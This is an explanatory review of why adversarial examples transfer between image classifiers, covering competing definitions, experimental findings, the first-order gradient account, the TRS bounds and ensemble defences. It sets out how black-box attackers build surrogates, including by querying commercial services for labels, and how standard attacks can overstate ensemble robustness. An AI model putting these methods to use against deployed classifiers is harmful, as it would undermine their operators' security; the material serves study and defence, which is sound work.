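# Can one theory explain why adversarial examples transfer between models?

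## What is adversarial transferability, and what must a theory of it explain?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Such inputs often fool other models too, including ones the attacker never had access to. This is called adversarial transferability. It matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a company's classifier can build their own, attack that, and submit the resulting example to the company's classifier. Transferability is also odd, because the attacker fitted the alteration to only one model, and the other may differ in its design, training data and random starting values.

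Since 2014, researchers have offered explanations based on the models' gradients, the training of the attacker's own model, the data, or the features inside the networks. These explanations do not all explain the same quantity, and whether they fit together depends partly on what each one explains.

### Models, gradients and attacks

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns a label. A neural network does this by computing a score for every possible label and picking the highest. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the output is far from the true label $y$. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the loss still depends on the input. The input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ lists how fast the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so an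 attacker wants to move the input that way.

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image and must keep it within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so that $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ in some stated norm. Under the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, while under the $\ell_2$ norm the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs the least computation of any method still in use because it takes only one step, $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$.

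The surrogate model is the one whose gradients the attacker uses, and the target model is the one on which the attacker then tries the result. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, a targeted attack at one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. (The "target" in "target model" and the one in "targeted attack" have nothing to do with each other. The vocabulary is unfortunate but everybody uses it.)

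Goodfellow and colleagues explain the basic mechanism with a linear model, which can also illustrate transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surrogate classifies 1,000-pixel images by computing a weighted sum of the pixels, answering "cat" if the sum is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, so they lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and raise every pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it from 0.5 to −0.5, and the answer becomes "dog".

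Two other models, targets B and C, have weights of the same size as the surrogate's and also give the clean picture a score of 0.5. B's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's on 800 pixels and opposite signs on 200. The altered picture therefore lowers B's score by 0.8 and raises it by 0.2, leaving it at −0.1, so B misclassifies the picture. C's weights match the surrogate's signs on only 700 pixels, so its score ends at 0.1 and it still classifies the picture as "cat".

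### Three definitions of transferability

Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, define transferability as a yes-or-no matter. For a surrogate $F$, a target $G$ and an adversarial example $x'$ that the attacker made from $x$ on $F$,

$$T_r(F,G,x) = \mathbb{1}\,[\,F(x)=G(x)=y \;\wedge\; F(x')\neq y \;\wedge\; G(x')\neq y\,].$$

The indicator is 1 when both models are right on the clean input and both are wrong on the altered one. In the targeted version, both must output the attacker's chosen label on the altered input. The theorems concern the probability, over inputs, that the indicator equals 1. In the toy case, the indicator is 1 for B and 0 for C.

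Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use a continuous quantity instead, the loss that the target reaches on the attack point:

$$T = \ell(y,\, x+\hat\delta,\, w),$$

where $w$ stands for the target's parameters and $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation optimised on the surrogate. There is no threshold here and no condition that the surrogate be fooled. With the loss that they use for two-class problems, which is simply the score with its sign reversed when the true class is the positive one, B reaches 0.1 and C reaches −0.1. That is a small difference in loss, and it happens to straddle the line between a success and a failure.

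Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, drop the single target altogether. They imagine a whole population of models, with parameters $\theta$ drawn from a distribution $\mathcal P_\Theta$, and take the expected loss of an adversarial example $z=(x',y)$ over that population:

$$L_P(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal P_\Theta}\,[\ell(f(\theta;x'),y)].$$

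Let $z^*$ be the example within the budget that has the highest expected loss. The transferability error of $z$ is the difference between that maximum and the expected loss of $z$, $TE(z,\varepsilon) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$, so a lower error means better transfer. When the population, budget and loss function are fixed, $L_P(z^*)$ is constant, so reducing the error means raising the expected loss of $z$.

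Suppose the population is half B and half C. The altered cat then has an expected loss of zero, the average of 0.1 and −0.1. How far this is from the best possible depends on how B and C relate to each other. If the 200 pixels on which B departs from the surrogate and the 300 on which C departs from it have none in common, no other alteration within the budget does better on average, and the transferability error is 0. If B's 200 all lie among C's 300, an attacker who knew both models could reach an expected loss of 0.4, and the error is 0.4. The indicator and the loss for each target are identical in the two situations. (Yao and colleagues set the budget in the $\ell_2$ norm and want a loss that is never negative. The toy keeps the maximum norm, and adding a constant to its loss would leave the error unchanged.)

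The increase in loss can also change while the indicator stays the same. Doubling all of C's weights leaves its label for every possible image unchanged, so the indicator cannot change, but the attack now raises C's loss by 0.8 instead of 0.4. The size of the target's gradient will therefore play a role in a theory of transfer about loss, but need not in one about labels. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient sizes across different kinds of model.

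The word "diversity" causes similar confusion. Yao and colleagues prove that transferability error falls when the models' predictions on the adversarial example vary more. Yang and colleagues prove that the guaranteed level of transfer falls when the surrogate's and the target's gradients are less alike. These results don't contradict each other, because the first is about the spread of predictions within a population of models and the second is about a particular pair. Yet Yao and colleagues, in their review of earlier theory, credit Yang and colleagues with the claim that less similar gradients improve transfer, which is the reverse of the bound in *TRS*.

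Experimenters have their own ways of measuring transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, report the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe a fooling rate that counts only the examples that fooled the surrogate. The choice of measure can matter a good deal. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM examples made on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 54.6% of the time. Under the definition in *TRS*, transfer to VGG-16 could not exceed 49.2%, because an example that fails to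 fool the surrogate does not count as a success.

### The facts to be explained

Szegedy and colleagues first examined transfer in 2013. According to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), they studied it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both between different models trained on the same data and between models whose training sets had no image in common. The second case is harder to explain, because the models can't share weaknesses merely by having memorised the same images.

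A year later Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that models fooled by the same example often give it the same wrong label. They made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, which responds only near particular points and so behaves very differently. When an example fooled both the maxout network and the softmax classifier, the two gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers concluded that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, and that this similarity makes the examples transfer, though they did not claim that it explains every case. They also trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds and averaged them. Examples made against one member fooled the whole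 ensemble 87.9% of the time, nearly as often as examples made against all twelve (91.1%).

Adversarial examples can also transfer between models that are not neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, showed transfer between pairs of quite different model types, including support vector machines and decision trees. A decision tree has no input gradient, so a theory based on comparing the gradients of surrogate and target cannot explain these cases without a further argument.

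Transfer across architectures is harder than all this suggests. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest between attackers and defenders, gave transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models, the dataset and other factors. The range is still wide in the 2026 benchmark, where a basic attack of ten small gradient steps on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and ViT, a vision transformer with a very different internal design, on 7.5%. GRA, a stronger attack in the same comparison, reached 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on ViT. Even the stronger attack transfers much less often to ViT than to VGG-16, and a theory has to explain this gap between families of architecture.

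The surrogate does not have to be accurate for the attack to work. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who has no large dataset and can only query the target for labels. The attacker gets labels for a handful of inputs (for digits, ten images of each) and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then shifts each input in the direction in which the surrogate's output varies most, gets labels for the shifted inputs, and trains again. When random noise replaced the shifted inputs, the surrogates failed to learn. The researchers wanted to copy the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its predicted label changes, with few queries, and explicitly did not aim for high accuracy. A deep network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples. With surrogates as simple as logistic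 regression, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

More recent work supports this. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), adversarial examples made on the small network ResNet-18 transferred better to several targets, including ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin, than those made on the much deeper ResNet-101. If higher accuracy made a model a better surrogate, we would expect ResNet-101 to have done better.

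Targeted attacks transfer much less than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues showed this using 100 photographs from the ImageNet dataset that all five of their networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. Untargeted examples transferred easily between the networks, but targeted examples made on one network almost never produced the chosen label on another.

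This result probably differs from the 84.6% agreement that Goodfellow and colleagues found because the two attacks had different goals. An untargeted attack can end at whichever wrong digit is nearest, and models may well agree on which digit that is, whereas the ImageNet attack had to reach a distant label that the attacker chose. Definitions of targeted transfer also differ. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) counts transfer as targeted whenever both models give the same wrong label, whether or not the attacker chose it, and by that definition the digit attacks achieved targeted transfer.

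Transfer rates also change when the surrogate and target swap roles. The table shows the percentage of examples that fooled the target in some of Liu and colleagues' untargeted results. They used 100 images, so each percentage point is one image.

| Models | Made on the first, tried on the second | Made on the second, tried on the first |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 | 61% | 89% |
| GoogLeNet, VGG-16 | 81% | 95% |
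| ResNet-50, ResNet-152 | 77% | 82% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-152 | 78% | 81% |

The last two differences are only a few images and may be noise. The two with GoogLeNet are harder to dismiss. GoogLeNet was both the easiest target for every other network and the poorest surrogate, which suggests that part of the asymmetry comes from individual models rather than pairs. Wu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that similarity between two models cannot by itself explain a transfer rate that depends on direction, because similarity is symmetric. Sharing an architecture family also didn't help transfer much in the data of Liu and colleagues, where examples made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as examples made on the two larger ResNets did.

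Attacks transfer better when they use several surrogates instead of one. Liu and colleagues optimised a single perturbation against several networks and, for the first time, got a network outside the group to assign the attacker's chosen label to a large proportion of targeted examples. Some of these examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, though the researchers did not know its model, training data or list of labels. By 2018 the competition report recommended ensembles as a standard way to raise transfer when the attacker cannot query the target.

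Surrogates that have had a little adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial examples to make them resist attack, also tend to produce examples that transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates. The earliest figures that seem relevant are weak evidence for this because they come from attacks on different targets. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on an adversarially trained network fooled an ordinary one 40.9% of the time, while examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. But the adversarially trained network was harder to fool, since even examples made directly against it worked only 17.9% of the time. Later studies compared surrogates on the same target.

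Some adversarial examples do not transfer, even under favourable conditions. Katzir and Elovici tested transfer under the most favourable conditions they could think of. They trained one surrogate on MNIST, made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images, and tried them on 100 targets that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. The architecture, training data and algorithm were the same. For each example they computed the share of targets it fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among examples made from the same image, and was 0.18 across all examples. So transfer is uneven even between nearly identical models, and much of the variation is associated with the source image. However, their attack produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, and Demontis and colleagues note that examples a surrogate misclassifies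 with high confidence generally transfer better. Liu and colleagues had seen the same thing on ImageNet, where the smallest perturbations that fooled one network did not transfer well to others.

### What "unified" could mean

Three ambitions go under the name of a unified theory, and an account could achieve one of them without the others.

The most modest kind of unified theory is a single formula from which the known results follow as special cases. Demontis and colleagues call their framework unifying in roughly this sense, because one optimisation problem covers both evasion attacks, which alter an input to a trained model, and poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data. Such a formula can have several terms with different origins. Yao and colleagues sort earlier theories by whether they deal with the data, the surrogate, the optimisation or the target. If that sorting is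 sound, the theories might be terms of one equation rather than rivals.

If transfer has a single cause, it should largely disappear when that cause is removed. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first candidate, a linear core that the models share. Liu and colleagues gave reason to doubt it. On ImageNet, they found that adversarial examples transferred between networks even though the networks' gradients were close to orthogonal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the networks all resemble one linear classifier.

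The third ambition, a practical one, is to find a single explanation for why different attack techniques increase transfer. Wang and colleagues divide the attacks they review into six classes. Some smooth the gradient over many steps, while others transform the image before computing the gradient, change the loss, or use more surrogate models. One explanation might cover all six classes even without a complete theory of why adversarial examples transfer at all.

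A theory of transferability should first explain all the facts above, including the ones that are hard to explain. For instance, similarity between decision boundaries explains transfer across architectures well, but poorly explains the effect of swapping the source and target models.

A theory's assumptions should also hold for real networks, and this has been tested for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a network is linear around the image. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces, so if the assumption held for them, the line from a clean image to its adversarial version would stay within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every piece along that line. It found that the line crossed many pieces, and that FGSM directions crossed more of them than random directions did. The paper also notes that a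 roughly constant gradient along the line would be enough for the argument, so the result counts against the assumption as stated more than against the whole explanation.

The hardest requirement is to predict new cases. Katzir and Elovici propose that an example transfers exactly when the clean input and the altered one lie on opposite sides of some decision boundary of the target. This is true, covers every fact and assumes almost nothing, but it comes close to restating what a misclassification is. They also conclude that an attacker without the target's parameters has practically no way to predict whether a given example will transfer. A better theory must rely on something measurable before the attack is tried, and must correctly rank surrogates, targets or images that were not used to build it.

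## How much of transfer between two models do their gradients explain?

For a small perturbation, the target's gradient at the clean input gives a good estimate of how much the target's loss will rise. Demontis and colleagues used this to write transfer as the product of the target gradient's length and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient. Anyone who has both models can compute these two quantities before trying an attack, so they are a natural starting point for a theory that has to predict new cases.

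### The first-order account

Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the clean input and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's. To first order, a perturbation $\hat\delta$ brings the target's loss to

$$\ell(y,x+\hat\delta,w)\approx \ell(y,x,w)+\hat\delta^\top g.$$

The attacker does not know $g$, and so picks the $\hat\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss the most. If the surrogate's loss is also roughly linear and the budget is in the $\ell_2$ norm, the best choice is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, $\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. The target's loss then rises by

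$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The right-hand side is what a white-box attacker gets, meaning one who can use the target's own gradient. The length of the surrogate's gradient has cancelled out, so the surrogate matters only through its direction.

Suppose an image has two pixels and an attacker can move it a distance of at most 0.1. The target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the surrogate's is (1, 0). An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient moves the image by (0.1, 0), which raises the target's loss by 0.3. A white-box attacker would follow the target's own gradient and move the image by (0.06, 0.08), which would raise the loss by 0.5. The ratio of the first increase to the second, 0.6, is the cosine of the angle between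 the gradients.

If the models swap roles, the attacker moves the image by (0.06, 0.08), and the loss of the new target, whose gradient is (1, 0), rises by only 0.06. The cosine is still 0.6, but the white-box maximum has dropped to 0.1. Wu and colleagues were right that similarity alone cannot make the transfer rate depend on which model is the source and which is the target. In this formula, that dependence comes from the length of the target's gradient.

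Under the maximum norm, FGSM is the best step to first order, and even the ratio of the target's loss increase to its largest possible increase then depends on which model is the source. In the first arrangement, the target's loss rises by 0.3 out of a possible 0.7. When the models swap roles, the new target's loss rises by 0.1 out of a possible 0.1.

The length of the gradient need not affect whether the label changes, as doubling target C's weights showed. Suppose the target separates two classes with a linear score and the clean image lies at a distance $d$ from the target's decision boundary. The attack moves the image $\varepsilon\cos\theta$ towards that boundary, and the label changes when $\varepsilon\cos\theta>d$. The two-pixel image moves 0.06 towards the target's boundary whichever model is the source, so swapping the two models changes the outcome only if one model's boundary is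 closer than 0.06 and the other's is farther away.

This may be part of the reason GoogLeNet was such an easy target in Liu and colleagues' data, since its boundaries may lie close to the images. Close boundaries would not explain why GoogLeNet was also the poorest surrogate. A surrogate affects the formula's result only through the cosine, so GoogLeNet's gradients would have to align worse with the other networks' gradients than those align with each other.

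The same inequality softens the finding that the networks' gradients were close to orthogonal. If the target's boundary lies at a twentieth of the budget, any cosine above 0.05 is enough. That sounds tiny, but two random directions in an image with 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Two gradients can therefore look almost orthogonal and still share far more than chance would give them. (The catch is that a budget twenty times the distance to the boundary may be well outside the region where a network's loss is anything like linear.)

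### Three measures and their tests

Demontis and colleagues define three measures, which they average over many inputs:

$$S=\|\nabla_x\ell\|_q,\qquad R=\cos\theta,\qquad V=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\hat\ell^{\,2}]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\hat\ell\,]^2.$$

$S$ is the size of the target's input gradient, in the norm that pairs with the attacker's norm ($q=2$ for an $\ell_2$ budget, $q=1$ for the maximum norm). $R$ is the gradient similarity, or alignment in the paper's terms. $V$ is the variability of the surrogate's loss landscape, meaning how much the surrogate's loss $\hat\ell$ at a given input would vary if the attacker retrained the surrogate on a fresh sample of data.

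The derivation yields only $S$ and $R$, but there is an informal argument for $V$. An attack usually takes many steps and ends at a local maximum of the surrogate's loss. If that maximum exists only because of the particular training sample, there is little reason to expect the target to have one in the same place.

Their experiments date from 2018 and use small models. For evasion, they took the handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, attacked 1,000 test images under an $\ell_2$ budget, and repeated everything ten times with new splits of the data. The models were linear support vector machines, support vector machines with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge regression, neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and random forests of 30 decision trees. Each came in a weakly and a strongly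 regularised version. (Regularisation is a penalty on complicated fits during training. For the forests, the researchers limited the depth of the trees instead.)

For each of the five kinds of model that have gradients, strong regularisation lowered $S$ and the error rate under white-box attack. It also made the model a better surrogate, and surrogates with a low $V$ tended to transfer better. The white-box and transfer comparisons of error rates both gave p-values below 0.01 for every kind of model, which with ten repetitions requires the same outcome all ten times. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the training images did about as well.

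As the formula predicts, alignment $R$ correlated significantly across pairs of models with the ratio of the target's error under transfer to its error under white-box attack. It also correlated with the similarity between the perturbation made on the surrogate and the one made on the target. Both correlations are between averages, taken over pairs of small two-class models. They show that $R$ tends to be higher for pairs where attacks transfer better, but they don't show what share of transfer gradients account for, or that $R$ could pick out the individual images whose adversarial versions transfer.

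Random forests don't fit the formula. The output of a decision tree is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient and the predicted rise in loss are zero almost everywhere. Yet small perturbations computed on most of the other models fooled the forests. Demontis and colleagues found that the trees had thresholds very close to the extremes of the pixel range. One tree output "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and "9" otherwise, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $\ell_2$ attack changes almost every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross at least one such threshold on every path through a tree.

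The second evasion test supports this explanation. It used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add at most 30 features to a malicious app. The results for the other models matched those on digits, but the forests were much more robust because a few added features seldom affect every tree. Transfer to trees, which Papernot and colleagues had found in 2016, therefore needs a separate explanation.

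The same derivation covers poisoning attacks if $\ell$ is the model's loss on clean validation data and the gradient is taken with respect to a point that the attacker adds to the training data. That gradient is harder to compute because moving the point affects the loss only by changing the trained parameters. The MNIST experiments used 500 clean training images and added up to 125 poisoning points, a fifth of the combined total.

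Alignment again correlated with transfer, but lower variability no longer went with better transfer. The best surrogates were mostly regularised about as strongly as the target, and among support vector machines a higher $V$ went with better transfer. A test on photographs of faces, with 300 training images, found no significant difference between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates, perhaps because the training sets were so small. Of the two measures that concern the surrogate, only alignment predicted transfer consistently for both evasion and poisoning.

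One result contradicts the first-order formula. Some poisoning points made on a surrogate damaged the target more than points optimised on the target itself. By the formula, a transfer attack can never beat a white-box attack, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues think the white-box attack got stuck in a poor local maximum, which a smoother surrogate helped the attacker avoid. If so, some of the effect depends on the optimiser's path, which gradients at the starting point cannot capture.

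### When gradients turn

The first-order account also fails if the target's gradient changes direction within the budget. Suppose a two-pixel image is at the origin, the surrogate's gradient there is (1, 0), and the target's loss is $x_2+50x_1^2$ plus a constant. The target's gradient at the origin is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the surrogate's, so the formula predicts no transfer. But a step of (0.1, 0) raises the target's loss by 0.5, five times as much as a step of the same length along the target's own gradient, because the target's gradient turns during the step and ends at (10, 1), nearly parallel to the surrogate's. If the coefficient were 0.5 instead of 50, the same step would raise the loss by only 0.005.

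This is why *TRS* puts model smoothness next to gradient similarity. A model is $\beta$-smooth if, for every label $y$ and any two inputs,

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x_1,y)-\nabla_x\ell(x_2,y)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2.$$

A small $\beta$ means that the gradient changes slowly. The target in the toy case has a $\beta$ of 100, or of 1 after the change. The paper then bounds the probability that its yes-or-no indicator of transfer, $T_r$, equals 1. Let $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest gradient similarity that the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ reach at any input with any label. (A later version of the theory compares gradients only locally.) For an attack that aims at the label $y_t$ within an $\ell_2$ budget, the lower bound is

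$$\Pr(T_r=1)\ge(1-\alpha)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest share of inputs on which the attack fails against the surrogate, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on clean inputs. The remaining two constants are

$$c_F=\max_x\frac{\min_y\ell_F(x',y)-\ell_F(x,y_t)+\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y_t)\|_2},$$

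$$c_G=\min_x\frac{\min_y\ell_G(x',y)-\ell_G(x,y_t)-\beta\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y_t)\|_2}.$$

A model outputs the label with the lowest loss. Apart from the $\beta$ term, which allows for curvature, each numerator is the change in the loss for $y_t$ needed to make $y_t$ the output. This change is normally negative because the loss has to fall. Dividing by the length of the gradient converts it into a distance the perturbation has to cover.

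The proof adds up the probabilities of the four ways transfer can fail: the surrogate is wrong on the clean input, the target is wrong on the clean input, the attack fails on the surrogate, or the attack fails on the target. Only the last probability is unknown.

The next step is a Taylor expansion with a remainder of at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, and let $u_F$ and $u_G$ be the gradients of the two models' losses for $y_t$, scaled to length 1. If the attack fails on the target, $\delta\cdot u_G>c_G$. If $\delta\cdot u_F>c_F$, the attack fails on the surrogate, which happens for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs.

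The unit vectors $u_F$ and $u_G$ have cosine $R$, so they lie $\sqrt{2-2R}$ apart, and $\delta\cdot u_F$ and $\delta\cdot u_G$ differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R}$. Hence $\delta\cdot u_G$ exceeds $c_F+\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$ for at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs, which gives an upper bound on the average of $\delta\cdot u_G$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a small average can only rarely be large, and this limits how often $\delta\cdot u_G$ can exceed $c_G$.

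*TRS* reads the result as $C-k\sqrt{1-R_{\min}}$ with positive constants $C$ and $k$, so that more similar gradients guarantee more transfer. Whether it guarantees any transfer at all depends on the constants. Suppose that the attack always works on the surrogate, that neither model makes errors on clean inputs, and that $c_G+\varepsilon$ is positive, without which the last step of the proof fails. The bound then reduces to

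$$\Pr(T_r=1)\ge\frac{c_G-c_F-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}}{c_G+\varepsilon},$$

which is above zero only if $c_G-c_F>\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$.

No pair of networks can meet this condition, so it doesn't matter that the paper gives no measured values of $c_F$, $c_G$ or $\beta$ for trained networks. On any input where the attack fools the surrogate, the Taylor inequalities from the proof imply that $c_F\ge\delta\cdot u_F$ and $c_G\le\delta\cdot u_G$. So $c_G-c_F\le\delta\cdot(u_G-u_F)$, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R_{\min}}$ by the cosine step. Clean errors and failed attacks only lower the bound further.

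We can check this by letting the surrogate and target be the same network. Every example that fools one then fools the other, so with a perfect attack the probability of transfer is 1. The gradients are identical, so $R_{\min}=1$ and the square root is zero. But $c_G$ is a minimum and $c_F$ a maximum of nearly the same expression, so their difference cannot be positive, and the theorem's lower bound on the probability of transfer is zero or negative.

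The paper's bound for untargeted attacks is slightly better because it can exceed zero, but a similar argument shows that this happens only if every example that fools the surrogate also fools the target, when transfer is already complete. So neither lower bound shows that similar gradients cause transfer, although the first-order formula still gives a good reason to expect that they do.

The upper bound has more content. For targeted attacks, it is

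$$\Pr(T_r=1)\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+R_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean inputs, $B$ is the greatest length that either model's gradient can have, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives to the attacker's label on a clean input. A high $\ell_{\min}$ means that both models firmly rule that label out.

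For transfer to happen, the perturbation must push the loss for the true label above the loss for $y_t$ in both models. It can lower the loss for $y_t$ by at most $\varepsilon B$, plus a correction for curvature. It could raise the loss for the true label by $\varepsilon B$ in one model, but it cannot point along two different gradients at once. Its angle with at least one of them is at least half the angle between them. The cosine of that half-angle is $\sqrt{(1+R)/2}$, so to first order the loss in that model can rise by at most $\varepsilon B\sqrt{(1+R)/2}$. At least one model must therefore have had an unusually high loss for the true label before the attack, and Markov's inequality limits how often that happens.

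The theorem's limit on transfer depends on both gradient similarity and smoothness, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, the average losses add up to 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5 and $\varepsilon B$ is 2.5. If the similarity between the models' gradients never exceeds 0 ($R_{\max}=0$) and $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1, at most about 16% of attacks transfer. Raising $R_{\max}$ to 1 makes the denominator negative, so the theorem sets no limit. If $R_{\max}$ stays at 0 but the models are less smooth, with $\beta\varepsilon^2$ at 0.8, the theorem again sets no limit.

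However, similarity makes a difference only within a narrow range, because going from identical to orthogonal gradients reduces the factor after $\varepsilon B$ only from 2 to about 1.71. If the denominator is positive even for identical gradients, the same reasoning shows that the attack will seldom fool the surrogate, so there is little to transfer. $R_{\max}$ is also a maximum over all inputs and labels, so it reaches 1 if the gradients line up at a single input and label, even if their similarity is low at the training images.

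### Training models whose gradients differ

*TRS* also turned its theory into a training method for ensembles, groups of models that classify together. If an adversarial example made on one member doesn't fool the others, the group as a whole should be harder to fool. For every pair of members, the method adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda_a\,|\cos\theta|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\Big).$$

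The cosine penalty pushes the two models' gradients towards orthogonality. It uses the absolute value of the cosine because exactly opposite gradients would mean the models contradict each other. The smoothness penalty involves searching near each training image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortening them there. It directly controls the gradients' length, on the theory that shorter gradients also change more slowly.

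The 2021 experiments used ensembles of three small ResNet-20 networks and compared them with several older methods. These included GAL, which penalises only the cosine between members' gradients, and DVERGE, which trains each member to resist perturbations made on the others. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images (small colour pictures in ten classes) that each ensemble still classified correctly. The white-box attack took 1,000 gradient steps. In the transfer attack, the attacker made 18 attempts per image on other ensembles and succeeded if any one worked.

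| Ensemble | No attack | White-box, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 88.3% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 22.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 35.7% | 83.3% | 28.2% |
| TRS | 86.7% | 50.2% | 82.3% | 55.0% |

An ordinary ensemble was 10.0% accurate under the weaker transfer attack and 0.0% accurate under the stronger one. The TRS ensemble was more robust but lost some accuracy on clean images, and each pass through the training data took nearly four times as long as with DVERGE.

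The researchers also trained ensembles with only one of the penalties to separate their effects. Under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.02, the ensemble trained with the cosine penalty alone classified 0.0% of images correctly, compared with 13.8% for the smoothness penalty alone and 15.1% for both together. On MNIST, the figures were 0.0%, 80.7% and 85.1%. Almost all the robustness came with the smoothness penalty. The upper bound is consistent with this, but so is the simpler first-order formula, in which shorter gradients make any model harder to fool, whatever the angle between the models' gradients.

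A more direct test is to make adversarial examples on one member and try them on the others. Examples made on one GAL member still transferred to the rest, but few did in the TRS and DVERGE ensembles, even though each member remained vulnerable to examples made on it. So the two penalties together reduced transfer between members. It is unclear how much each contributed, because the single-penalty experiments measured the robustness of whole ensembles.

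Other researchers had already found that dissimilar gradients alone give little protection. *DVERGE* (2020) reported that a GAL ensemble of three models kept 9.3% accuracy under white-box attack at ε = 0.01 and 0.3% at ε = 0.02. A GAL ensemble of eight kept 38.8% and 9.4%, about the same as a DVERGE ensemble of three.

Training models to have dissimilar gradients can make the standard attack fail without making the models any safer, so robustness measured with that attack may be overstated. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied ensembles that pick one member at random for each input. The standard attack on such an ensemble follows the gradient of the members' average loss. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the ensemble has two linear members with orthogonal gradients, each with its boundary 0.8ε away. The standard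 attack moves halfway between the two gradients, gets only 0.71ε closer to each boundary, and fools neither member. An attacker who targeted just one member would fool the ensemble half the time.

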